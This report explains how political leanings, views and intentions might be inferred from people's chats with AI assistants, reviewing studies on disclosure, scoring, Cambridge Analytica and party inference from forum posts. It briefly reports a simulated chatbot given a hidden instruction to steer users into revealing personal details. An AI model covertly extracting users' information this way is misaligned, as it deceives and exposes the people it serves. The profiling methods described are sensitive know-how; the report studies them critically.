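# Inferring political attitudes and intentions from people's conversations with AI assistants

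## What is being inferred, from what, and by whom

People tell AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude a lot about their lives, and some of it bears on their politics. Political inference from chats is the attempt to use those conversations to work out which political side a person leans toward, what they think about particular issues, whether they oppose those in power, or what they plan to do. The usual tool is a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to read and write prose, which is also the kind of system that runs the assistant. It analyzes the chat log, the stored record of what the user typed and what the assistant answered.

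Suppose a woman in Chicago asks an AI assistant three questions in one week. On Monday she says she is a freelance illustrator and asks which tax form covers her income. On Wednesday she asks whether a march of about 200 people needs a permit. On Friday she asks what a Taylor Swift song is about. She never mentions a political party or a candidate.

An observer with a language model could still try to infer her politics and plans from this. The tax question gives her occupation and perhaps a hint of her income. The permit question suggests that she is organising a protest, but a journalist, a student writing an essay or a shopkeeper on the route could ask the same thing, and it doesn't show what the march is for. The song is a faint cultural hint. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, in Reddit posts about music, a model's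 party guesses were more confident where the words "Taylor Swift" appeared, although music was one of the weaker topics overall. The observer might end up with a note reading "self-employed, Democrat, planning a demonstration", but she told the assistant only that she is self-employed, and the other two are guesses.

### Disclosure and inference

A disclosure is something a user explicitly states about themselves. An inference is a guess, drawn from what the user wrote, about something they did not state. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps from disclosure to inference. Software first extracts the stated facts from a person's messages, which are roughly what an assistant's memory feature stores. A model then draws conclusions from those facts using its general knowledge of the world. In the paper's example, Alice asks for help with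 a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She has not described her job, her health or how she gets on with the manager, but a model can make a plausible guess at all three from what it has learned about how offices work.

The researchers also built a tool that runs both steps on a user's own ChatGPT history and attaches a confidence figure to each conclusion. In their illustration, a user mentions a fever and says she can still send some client work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill. The model estimated that figure itself, and nobody has checked it against how she felt.

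The distinction matters because users can withhold or delete a disclosure, but find it harder to prevent inferences from the rest of what they write. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, removed the messages in which ChatGPT users identified themselves, and a model could still often tell a user's country and gender from the remaining messages. A disclosure misleads if the user was lying, joking or writing on someone else's behalf, while an inference misleads whenever the user is unlike the people the model associates with the user's words.

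Some research papers count it as "inference" when a model simply picks up a trait that the writer stated. A high score may then partly reflect what people said outright. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example of inference. A commenter who had no intention of giving a location complained about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 placed the commenter in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

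### Four targets

In the note on the Chicago woman, the observer moved from a political party to a plan as if they were the same kind of fact. An observer might try to infer any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

Party alignment is the party or side a person leans toward. American studies usually reduce it to two labels, and a researcher can check a guess by asking the person.

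Views on single issues, such as abortion, rent control or a war, are only loosely related to party affiliation. The illustrator could vote for Democrats all her life and still want lower taxes on the self-employed.

Dissent is opposition to those in power, whether or not it is lawful where the person lives. A party label is not enough to identify it, because a Democrat is in opposition under a Republican president but not under a Democratic one, and the label is almost useless in a one-party state. Attendance at a march is not enough either, because people also march in support of governments.

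Intention is what a person plans to do, such as vote, protest or break a law. Unlike the other three, it concerns the future. The illustrator may drop the idea by Thursday, and an observer who guesses that she will march can check only by waiting. A model that separates Democrats from Republicans fairly well has not shown that it can infer intentions. The low base rate (the share of people who have the trait) makes inferring them even harder.

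### Who could be looking

Whether an observer can answer the three questions depends first on access to the conversations. The seven observers in the table differ greatly in that access, and they have different aims.

| Observer | What it would need | What it would most likely look for |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant itself | The current conversation; for earlier ones, a memory feature | Whatever helps it tailor the answer |
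| The company that runs it | The logs it already stores, and a decision to analyse them | Breaches of its rules; material for personalisation and advertising |
| An advertiser | A company willing to match adverts to conversations, or an app that passes data on | Interests, and in a campaign season party and issues |
| An opponent in court | A case, and an order against the user or the company | What the user knew and planned |
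| A police force | A legal demand to the company, or the user's unlocked device | Intention, usually after a crime |
| A security service | Legal power over the company, or a covert way into its systems or the user's device | Dissent and intention |
| A thief | A password, a device or a leaked copy of the logs | Anything that would embarrass the user |

The assistant needs the least additional access, because it already has the conversation, and it can also ask the user questions. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with an ordinary public task, such as giving travel advice, and a hidden instruction to draw out personal details. It managed to steer conversations towards those details. The users were also simulated, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how often real people would fall for it.

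An advertiser may never see the conversation, because the AI company can pick the audience on its behalf. OpenAI has introduced adverts that draw on what a conversation is about. Users seem to distinguish between the company and its customers. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The participants were mostly curious and fairly relaxed about the company holding these inferences, but markedly less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using them. People who agree to upload their chat histories are probably more relaxed than most, which makes their unease about advertisers more notable.

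Courts already use chatbot conversations as evidence. In February 2026 a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defence notes he had drafted with Claude, as Arshad (2026) reports in *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court*. IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence in US Court* (2026) warns that conversations with a chatbot lack the legal privilege that protects talks with a lawyer. According to Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, the Washington Post counted at least 12 American cases in two years that used such records, and experts say the chats reveal thought and intention with unprecedented clarity. That may be true in court, where lawyers are reading one known person's words about a past event, but it is far harder to pick out, from millions of users, someone who is about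 to do something.

The table leaves out some routes. Researchers also receive chat logs, and some logs end up in public datasets, usually with the names removed. Text can also reach companies through software that people rarely think of as AI. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, mentions grammar checkers, PDF readers and meeting notetakers that may send what they handle to a company's servers. The guide also notes that the risk depends on the task, so summarizing last season's television is less risky than documenting human rights abuses.

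### What a score means

Most claims about how well a model infers politics are reported as a score, very often an F1 score. Suppose researchers have the chat logs of 100 people, of whom 40 vote Democrat and 60 do not. From the logs, a model labels 30 people as Democrats. It is right about 24 and wrong about 6, so it misses 16 of the 40 Democrats.

Precision is the share of the model's positive labels that are right: 24 out of 30, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the real cases that the model found: 24 out of 40, or 0.60. F1 combines them in a kind of average, the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two figures, so that a model cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on only one of them:

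F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.80 × 0.60) ÷ (0.80 + 0.60) ≈ 0.69

A score like the model's F1 of 0.69 means little without a baseline, which is the score someone could get without reading the logs. Labeling all 100 people Democrats gives a precision of 0.40, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.57, so the model improves on that baseline by 0.12. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, also needs a baseline. The model labels 78 of the 100 people correctly, while a rule that always answers "not a Democrat" gets 60 right. Google's machine learning course gives an extreme example in which only 1% of cases have the trait, so a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate but useless, because it never finds the trait.

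Many published F1 figures are averages. When a study sorts people into several groups, it calculates an F1 for each group and then averages them. A macro F1 counts every group equally. A weighted F1 counts each group by its size, which makes a model look better when one group is much larger than the others. For example, if 90 users in 100 belong to the same group, guessing that group every time gives a weighted F1 of about 0.85. With two groups of equal size, guessing at random gives a macro F1 of about 0.5, which Lee and colleagues use as the baseline for their party guesses.

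### Facebook Likes and Cambridge Analytica

Researchers were inferring political views from digital traces before today's AI assistants existed. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) reduced the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers to 100 underlying dimensions, then fitted a statistical model to predict traits the volunteers had reported. Their figure for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans was 85%, meaning that, given one random Democrat and one random Republican, the model would tell which was which 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It is not the share of individuals whose party the model would identify correctly. The useful Likes were seldom explicitly political; for example, fans of Hello Kitty were more likely to hold Democratic views. The researchers warned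 that such predictions, even incorrect ones, could threaten a person's freedom or life.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, wanted to sell this kind of profiling to campaigns. *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the company, describes the method. Working with the academic Aleksandr Kogan, the company paid some 250,000 to 270,000 Americans a few dollars each to answer surveys and give an app access to their Facebook data. Kogan trained a model on their answers and Likes. The app also collected the data of 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, whom he could then score without surveying them. The scores had separate items for political orientation, how often a person voted, party loyalty and views on particular controversies. The FTC later found that the company had harvested the data by deception. Britain's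 data-protection regulator, the ICO (2020), examined the company's seized computers and found mostly off-the-shelf tools and some scepticism among its own staff. It judged that accuracy on people outside the training data was "likely much lower".

### What language models changed

Both projects had the same expensive first step. They had to find many people willing to hand over their data together with the answers the model would learn to predict, and then fit the model. For Cambridge Analytica, the app and the analysis cost more than half a million dollars, and half of the survey-takers at first refused access to their Facebook data.

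A language model needs no special training to infer personal traits from writing, because its general training has already taught it associations between places, habits, turns of phrase and kinds of people. In Staab and colleagues' procedure, the observer gives an off-the-shelf model a person's writing with a fixed instruction, and the model returns a list of guessed traits with reasons. They tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles. About 85% of the best model's first guesses matched the researchers' labels, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and a 240th of the time. The researchers made those labels by reading the profiles, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human readers, who can be wrong. The eight traits ranged from age and income to place of birth and did not include politics.

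The old surveys also let the builders measure how often their model was wrong, because they knew the true answers for some people. Someone who feeds a single stolen chat history to a language model has no such answers to check against. The model would attribute a party and a plan to the Chicago illustrator, with a paragraph of fluent reasons, and the thief would have no way of telling how often such paragraphs are mistaken.

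## How much politics people put into their chats

A stolen chat history may contain few political clues. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, searched 4.30 million conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most of the political conversations were requests for practical help, and only a minority contained an opinion.

The conversations came from three public collections. WildChat supplied 3.18 million, from chatbots that its creators hosted using OpenAI's models. Visitors had to agree beforehand that their conversations might be collected and released. LMSYS-Chat has 991,075 conversations from mid-2023, when people visited a public website to try out and compare language models. ShareChat has 129,337 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity made public by creating a share link.

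### How Zu coded the messages

Zu counts a message as political if it concerns real-world public power or governing. This includes elections, parties, wars and dealings with officials, such as asking how to transfer social insurance from one area to another. It excludes office politics and politics in fictional worlds. Zu counts a whole conversation as political if the user sends even one political message.

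A small language model first filtered out messages with no plausible political content. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then coded the rest using the same instructions. They labelled each message as political or not, assigned it one of twelve topics, and recorded what the user was trying to do. Where users revealed a view of their own, the models also placed it on economic and social left-right scales and rated how heated it was from 0 to 3. Praising or condemning fascism counts as a view, but asking what it is doesn't. The main results use GPT-4.1-mini's labels, with Claude's as a check.

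Zu then compared the labels with human coding of 3,000 messages, 1,000 from each collection. The human coders considered 1,287 of them political, and the model found 1,188 of those, a recall of 0.92. It also labelled 355 messages political that the humans had not, for a precision of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.84. The 3.9% is therefore probably too high. The model had already marked about 230 of the 355 false positives for human review.

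Zu did not use the hand-coded messages to test whether the models could tell when users were giving their own opinion. For this ability, Zu reports only the correlations between the two models' scores, which were 0.71 for economic position and 0.75 for heat. The counts of stated opinions are therefore less certain than the counts of political conversations.

Searching for political words would have been a poor substitute for the model's labels. Zu tried a fixed list of terms, which matched 6.9% of all conversations but missed more than half of those the model had labelled political. Only about a quarter of the matches had that label. Many requests for help with an official form contain no obviously political words, and plenty of ordinary legal or business text contains some.

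### What people ask for

In 64.7% of 248,935 political messages, users sought information or an explanation. They asked for help with writing in 13.0%, and asked the assistant to summarize, translate or otherwise process a document in 11.8%. They stated an opinion or argued a case in only 9.4%. About 0.3% of messages were about organizing, such as protests, petitions and campaigning. The Chicago illustrator's question about a permit for a march would probably count as a request for information.

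Elections make up a small share of political conversations. In WildChat they account for 4.8%, compared with about 18.7% each for policy and legislation and for government services. *State of the Prompt*, a Rutgers University analysis of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by 65,689 American adults, found a similar mix. About 7.8% of the conversations involved politics, government or law. Of these, 53% concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, documents or legal situation, and 43% concerned society at large.

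A question about food stamps or inheritance tax doesn't show how the person asking it votes, although someone who asks about food stamps may well be poor and someone who asks about inheritance tax may expect to inherit.

Longer conversations are more likely to be political. In WildChat, 2.6% of conversations with a single user message are political, compared with 12.4% of those with eleven or more. People also reveal opinions when they disagree with the assistant. According to a working paper from the Rutgers project, 19% of political conversations contained a reaction to ChatGPT's answers, and in 80% of disputes over an answer, users were asserting a view they already held.

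### How often users state a view

| Collection | Political conversations, as a share of all | Political conversations with a stated view | Stated views, as a share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3.3% | 8.2% | about 1 in 370 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 3.9% | 10.6% | about 1 in 240 |
| ShareChat | 18.7% | 27.8% | about 1 in 19 |

The last column multiplies the other two. For WildChat, 3.3% × 8.2% is 0.27%, or roughly one conversation in 370. ShareChat's rate is much higher because people chose which conversations to share. They may share a political conversation because they are proud of the argument or want to pass it on, but they have less reason to share a routine question, such as one about a parking fine. The rate in ordinary private logs should be closer to WildChat's.

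A person's full chat history is more likely than a single conversation to contain a stated political view. The median participant in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of complete histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, had 60 conversations. If stated views were spread evenly at WildChat's rate, about 15% of histories that long would contain at least one. The real figure is likely to be lower, because politics clusters in some people's chats. The Rutgers participants averaged about 52 conversations each, and 7.8% of conversations were political. An even spread would have given nearly everyone at least one political conversation, but only 47% of people had any, partly because some people barely use ChatGPT. It is still likely that many histories contain no stated view and a few contain a great many.

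A stated view does not always show which side a user is on, either. Zu's examples include a user who argued that JD Vance is a conservative and can hardly be called far-right. A Republican might write that, but so might a Democrat who likes precise terms. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, lists a question about whether it is fair to call Barack Obama a "fraud" for failing to address the issues he campaigned on in 2008. A lifelong opponent or a disappointed supporter on his left could have asked it.

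For most users, then, an observer would have to work from the many indirect signs in conversations about other things. Practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%, according to the OpenAI data in Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). Users also seem to open up over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), another study of donated histories, found that participants began with a narrow set of uses and gradually moved to more sensitive subjects such as health. In all four countries Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, the share of conversations in which users mainly express themselves grew over three years from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. Personal facts also build up in chats, and Zaman and Garimella audited 1.24 million donated messages for twenty kinds of them.

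A model asked to infer a political leaning from indirect signs will usually supply one, even when the evidence is weak. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers about this problem when they use Claude to label large numbers of conversations. In its example, Claude is asked about a user's attitude to running and may decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is done sitting down. The appendix recommends offering an explicit "n/a" option. Zu's instructions did that, and they told the models not to infer ideology from the topic alone. An observer who omits the "n/a" option could end up with a political label for every user, most of them based on very little evidence.

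### Who is in the collections

None of Zu's three collections is a sample of all AI users, and Zu does not treat them as one. People had to find the WildChat chatbots and agree to the release of what they typed. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in WildChat, notes that this method might attract people with sensitive or disallowed tasks. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research in which heavy users dominated WildChat more than they did a random sample of Microsoft Copilot conversations. LMSYS-Chat drew people who wanted to test models. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say that such public collections lean toward technical users. WildChat records times and countries but not how its users vote, so researchers cannot use it to check guesses about users' parties.

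The figure depends on the users and on how political conversation is defined. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 3.5% of 42,300 American WildChat conversations were political, compared with Zu's figure of 2.3% for North America. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

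Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data on the same assistant from April and May 2026 and found that about half a percent of conversations were political. This is lower than Anthropic's 5.75% mostly because the definitions differ. Free Systems counted conversations filed mainly under "politics and public record", one of 189 topics, while Anthropic included any that touched on public affairs, such as academic research and dealings with government services. The narrower figure is probably the better guide to how much material there is for an observer looking for opinions.

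Counting people instead of conversations gives much larger numbers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) notes that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey. This is compatible with the small shares above, because a person who asks one question about a ballot measure and 200 about other things counts as using AI for politics, even though only about 0.5% of their questions are political.

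### Elections and sudden news

The share of stated views changes over time. Zu used the moment when the Associated Press, a news agency, called the 2024 American presidential race for Donald Trump as a dividing line. Zu fitted one trend to the conversations before the call and another to those after it, then measured the gap between the two trends at that moment. People knew the election date years in advance, but not the winner, so a sudden jump at that point is likely to be a response to the result.

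The political share of conversations rose by 3.9 percentage points among American users and by 1.0 among users elsewhere. How Americans wrote about politics changed more. The share of their political conversations that contained a stated view rose by 8.5 points and the share with heated language by 6.4 points, while neither changed clearly abroad. If the American share with a stated view started near WildChat's overall 8.2%, it roughly doubled. The rise was just as large in political conversations that were not about the election.

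The rise in stated views held up when Zu used Claude's labels instead of GPT's, but the rise in the political share shrank from 3.7 points to 0.2. The timing is approximate, since moving the dividing line six hours earlier gave nearly the same jump in stated views. That fits with people reacting to the returns as they came in during the night. These results also come from only one election and one collection of chats.

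More recent figures from Claude also show political use rising around elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the political share of conversations by about 20%. The rise was much larger in November. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American Claude.ai conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, around ten times the share in the week it had studied earlier. Before the 2024 vote, election-related activity reached just over 1% of all use of Anthropic's products, according to a company report summarized in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*.

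Most of the midterm users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or choose when they asked about judicial races and ballot measures. Someone who wants help choosing has a good reason to explain what they care about, so these few conversations may reveal more than far more questions about polling hours would.

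### Less free countries

Using WildChat's country data, Zu found that politics came up in 3.1% of conversations from democratic countries, 3.8% from partly free ones and 4.0% from authoritarian ones. The share was also higher where the internet is closed (3.9%) than where it is open (2.9%). Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest share of any region, at 5.8%. Similarly, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that current affairs was a distinct local use of ChatGPT in their histories from Nigeria.

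Zu suggests that people may turn to a chatbot for political information that is censored, expensive or distrusted at home. The higher share of information requests in authoritarian countries, 62.1% of political use against 54.7% in democracies, fits that explanation. But the difference could also come from which people use the service. Where OpenAI's services are hard to reach, the people who make the effort may be unusually political or may want a foreign source for a particular reason, while people with casual questions, such as ones about recipes, are missing from the total. Zu's comparison cannot separate the two explanations, and a gap of 0.9 points is small compared with the differences between collections.

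People in the countries where a wrong guess about their politics could do the most harm seem to discuss politics with chatbots at least as often as people elsewhere, and they do so mainly by asking questions. Even text that looks like a declaration of loyalty can mislead. Zu's categories include help with party-membership applications and ideological study materials, but someone drafting an application may believe in the party or may just want a promotion.

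### Email, photos and search history

Assistants can now read things that users haven't typed into a chat. eWeek's *Google Pushes Gemini Across Search, Gmail, and Chrome* describes "Personal Intelligence", an opt-in feature that lets Google's assistant Gemini connect data from Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. An inbox may contain a receipt for a campaign donation or a newsletter from a trade union, and a photo library may contain pictures from a march. Each of these could reveal more about a person's politics than a year of questions about taxes and recipes.

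Some of this material can then enter the chat log. If a user asks for a summary of the week's email, the assistant's stored answer may mention the donation. It may also include a friend's complaint about the mayor, although the friend never chose to tell an AI company anything. Zu and the Rutgers researchers coded only what users typed, so their counts leave out whatever reaches an assistant this way.

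## How a language model derives political leaning from ordinary text

Language models can, to a limited degree, guess a person's party from writing that is not about politics. The most detailed evidence on how they do it comes from Lee and colleagues' March 2026 study of public posts on two websites, where people argued about cars, health, films and many other topics.

### Sorting statements and guessing authors

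Classifying a statement as left-wing or right-wing is much easier than guessing someone's politics from their post about gardening. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to place political posts on a left-right scale. The paper first tested the model on two existing sets of political statements. The model classified 98% of one set correctly and 84.5% of the other, which came from a Pew Research Center survey of Harris and Trump supporters.

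Politicians' tweets are harder to label because not all of them are about politics. In *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023), GPT-4 labeled 500 tweets by American politicians, half from each party. Tweets that praised Donald Trump, then president, were easy to label, while one mourning a friend's death was nearly impossible. GPT-4 still did better than the human experts. But politicians tweet partly to show which side they are on, and someone asking an assistant about a tax form isn't trying to do that.

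An ordinary post contains no political statement to classify, so the model has to rely on associations it learned in training. Even simple software can find some of these patterns. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) trained basic classifiers on Reddit comments and found that they often beat a naive guess at traits such as gender and country of origin, though their performance varied widely between forums.

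### From many texts to one verdict

Lee and colleagues gave the model one text at a time, each containing everything a person had written in one debate or forum. The model had to label each text "Republican" or "Democratic", with no option to answer "neither", and rate its confidence as a whole number from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared three ways of combining a person's labels into a single verdict.

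Suppose someone has written in five forums, and the model returns these labels:

| Forum | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | Republican | 1 |
| Home repair | Republican | 2 |
| Television | Republican | 2 |
| Schools | Democratic | 4 |
| Electric cars | Democratic | 5 |

A majority vote counts each label once. Republican wins by three to two.

A confidence-weighted average counts Republican as 1 and Democratic as 0, and gives each label a weight equal to its confidence:

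(1×1 + 2×1 + 2×1 + 4×0 + 5×0) ÷ (1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 5) = 5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.36

The result is below 0.5, so the verdict is Democratic.

The maximum-confidence method uses only the text with the highest confidence. Here that is the post about electric cars, so the result is again Democratic. If several texts tie for the highest confidence, the method averages their labels.

The two methods that use confidence did better than majority voting. On non-political Reddit texts, in a test that split the data into five parts, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a macro F1 score of 0.642 with a majority vote, 0.693 with the weighted average and 0.689 with maximum confidence, where chance is about 0.5. Most posts about fishing, for example, contain no clue to the author's party, but the model has to pick one anyway. A majority vote gives these near-random picks as much weight as picks based on revealing posts.

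Reddit users in the study had about 23 texts each, and the maximum-confidence method kept an average of 2.4 of them. The inferred leaning can therefore depend on two or three remarks, which could include a joke or a quotation from someone else. A long history helps the observer mainly because it is more likely to contain a revealing remark.

### The people in the study

The first group came from Debate.org, a website where two people publicly argued for and against a proposition. The researchers used 22,265 texts from debates held between 2007 and 2018, written by 3,511 users who had stated their party on their profiles (1,735 Democrats and 1,776 Republicans). Debaters had filed each debate under one of 23 topics, and the researchers treated debates outside "Politics" as general discussion.

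Reddit doesn't record its users' parties, so the researchers inferred them from where users posted. They collected comments from two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and dropped users whose comments there had a negative average score, assuming that each community downvotes its opponents. They drew 1,000 users from each forum and labelled them Republican or Democrat by forum. They then gathered up to 100 recent comments by each user from across Reddit, excluding the two partisan forums. After they removed very short and very long comments, 1,992 users and 45,960 texts remained.

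The researchers ran GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that people can run on their own computers. They gave GPT-4o no examples but gave Llama a couple, because without them it often failed to answer in the required format.

### How well it worked

| Macro F1 for GPT-4o | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Single text, all topics | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| Single text, non-political | 0.619 | 0.606 |
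| Single text, political | 0.711 | 0.776 |
| One verdict per person, non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| One verdict per person, political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

A single non-political text is a weak clue to a person's politics. The two groups are nearly equal in size, so a macro F1 of 0.61 means the model misclassifies roughly four texts in ten. Combining a person's texts helps a lot on Reddit, where the model then misclassifies about one person in five, and less on Debate.org, where it misclassifies almost one in three. The number of texts probably explains much of the difference, since Reddit users had about 21 non-political texts each and Debate.org users about five.

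Lee and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with conventional classifiers, which they trained on 80% of the data, with labels. The best of these scored 0.612 on single non-political texts from Debate.org and 0.579 on those from Reddit. GPT-4o scored 0.007 higher on Debate.org, a difference that was not statistically significant.

GPT-4o's lead grew when the researchers combined each person's texts. On non-political Reddit texts it scored 0.693 per person, against 0.619 for the best conventional classifier. Most of that lead came from weighting its predictions by confidence, since it scored only 0.642 with a plain majority vote. The researchers used majority voting for all the conventional classifiers because, they say, these do not produce confidence scores. But one of them, logistic regression, produces a probability that could have served as a weight, so the comparison probably overstates GPT-4o's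 advantage.

GPT-4o also needed no labelled examples, which matters more in practice than a small lead in the scores. Llama-3.1-8B could also infer political leaning, though less well. It scored 0.520 on single non-political Reddit texts, barely better than chance, and 0.640 per person with maximum confidence.

### Which topics are most revealing

Some topics were far more useful to the model than others, and Lee and colleagues looked for the reason in two places. One was how closely the language of a topic resembles the language of politics. They turned the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how close each topic lay to "Politics". On Debate.org, the closer a topic was, the better GPT-4o guessed the parties of people writing about it, with a correlation of 0.57 when the researchers compared the debates themselves and 0.62 when they compared only the titles.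 (A correlation of 0 would mean no relation, and 1 a perfect one.)

The other was how many of the people discussing a topic also discuss politics. One of the researchers' measures of this, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of people active in both topics by the number active in either. If 100 people post about cars, 200 post about politics and 50 do both, the similarity is 50 ÷ 250, or 0.2. This overlap correlated at 0.63 with GPT-4o's performance on Debate.org. The researchers suggest that politically active people carry their political vocabulary and habits of argument into other discussions.

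If that is right, the method should work less well on people with little interest in politics, who make up a large part of any assistant's users. It also means that text classified as non-political can still be close to politics. GPT-4o sorted the Reddit forums into topics based on their descriptions, and those it put outside "Politics" included MarchAgainstNazis (under "Society"), climateskeptics ("Science") and AskLibertarians ("Philosophy"). Comments in these forums reveal more about their authors' politics than questions about home repairs do.

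To check for this problem, the researchers trained a separate classifier to recognise political text, used it to remove such text from the general topics, and tested the models again on the half of the data that they had not used for training. GPT-4o's per-person score with maximum confidence was then 0.670 on Debate.org and 0.722 on Reddit. The Reddit score is well below the original 0.799, although the two samples differ. The filter was weak on Reddit, with a macro F1 of 0.673, so some political text must have remained.

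The same check shows that a person's texts are not independent clues. After filtering, a single Reddit text scored 0.578. If 21 texts were each right 58% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about three-quarters of the time. The actual majority vote scored 0.613, probably because the model repeats the same mistake about a person. For example, a Democrat who hunts and goes to church may look Republican in both the hunting forum and the Bible forum.

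### Which words are most revealing

To find which words revealed political leaning, Lee and colleagues averaged the model's confidence over all the texts on a topic that contained a given word. Openly political words such as "tax", "abortion" and "climate" had high averages, as did "Tesla" in discussions of cars and "boomer" in entertainment. Words with low averages included "penny" in economics, "foods" in health and "car" in discussions of cars. In every topic, the model's guesses were also more accurate on texts containing words with high averages.

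The researchers also measured which side used each word more:

f = Republican rate ÷ (Republican rate + Democratic rate)

If Republicans use a word twice in every 100,000 words and Democrats use it six times, f is 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 0.25, which makes it a mostly Democratic word. On Reddit, "EV" and "Rivian", a maker of electric cars, were mostly Democratic words. But many of the words with high confidence had an f close to 0.5, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", which both parties wrote about equally often. Counting these words would not help tell the parties apart, so the model has to use what the person wrote around them.

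These averages show which words appear in texts where the model guesses confidently, but a word may only appear alongside something more telling. Deleting the word and asking the model again would test its effect more directly. The cues can also go out of date. The Reddit comments date from around September 2024, shortly after Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. A remark about owning a Tesla may have suggested one party in 2020 and another in 2025, so a model that learned the older association could get the owner's party wrong.

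### How far the result carries

Everyone in the study was labeled a Democrat or a Republican. The study included no independents, supporters of smaller parties or nonvoters. The model could only choose between the two parties, so it would have assigned these people to one of them as well, and the scores would not have reflected those errors.

The even split also affects how often a label is right. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans, which is close to the Reddit result. In a group of 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, it labels 500 people Republican, and 400 of those labels are right. In a city sample of 800 Democrats and 200 Republicans, it correctly labels 160 of the Republicans but also labels 160 of the Democrats as Republican. Half of its Republican labels are now wrong, although its accuracy for each party hasn't changed. An observer who assumed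 that everyone in the city sample was a Democrat would also be right 80% of the time.

The Reddit labels are themselves guesses, since nobody asked the users how they vote. Five of the researchers tested the labels by reading 50 comments, each with the title of the post it answered, and judging which party the writer supported. Individually they matched the label 85% of the time, and by majority vote 92%. This suggests the labels are fairly reliable for these comments, which came from the partisan forums and were often openly political. But people who post in r/Conservative and win approval there are surely more partisan than most Republicans, and Lee and colleagues say their users were more willing than average to signal their allegiance.

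The models may also have been trained on some of these posts. The Debate.org collection is public and includes the users' stated parties. OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4o's training data, so the researchers could not rule out that its guesses drew partly on something other than the text it was given.

People write differently in public forums than in private chats with AI assistants. A debater on Debate.org is trying to win an argument, and a Reddit user is usually reacting to something. People mostly ask an assistant for information or help, and they often paste in text that somebody else wrote. They may also be franker with an assistant than with strangers. Only tests on real chat histories, not scores on forum posts, can show whether these differences make political leaning harder or easier to infer from chats.

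### Earlier tests on other traits

Lee and colleagues were extending a line of research that had left politics out. Staab and colleagues chose their eight traits in 2023 with the US Census Bureau's datasets in mind, and the census does not ask how people vote. GPT-4's accuracy varied widely between the traits:

| Trait | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
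| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

These figures look much better than the ones for party, but the tests differed in ways that favoured GPT-4. Staab and colleagues drew comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and they scored the model only on traits that a human reader could infer with reasonable certainty. Lee and colleagues scored party predictions for every person, whether or not the person's writing contained any clue.

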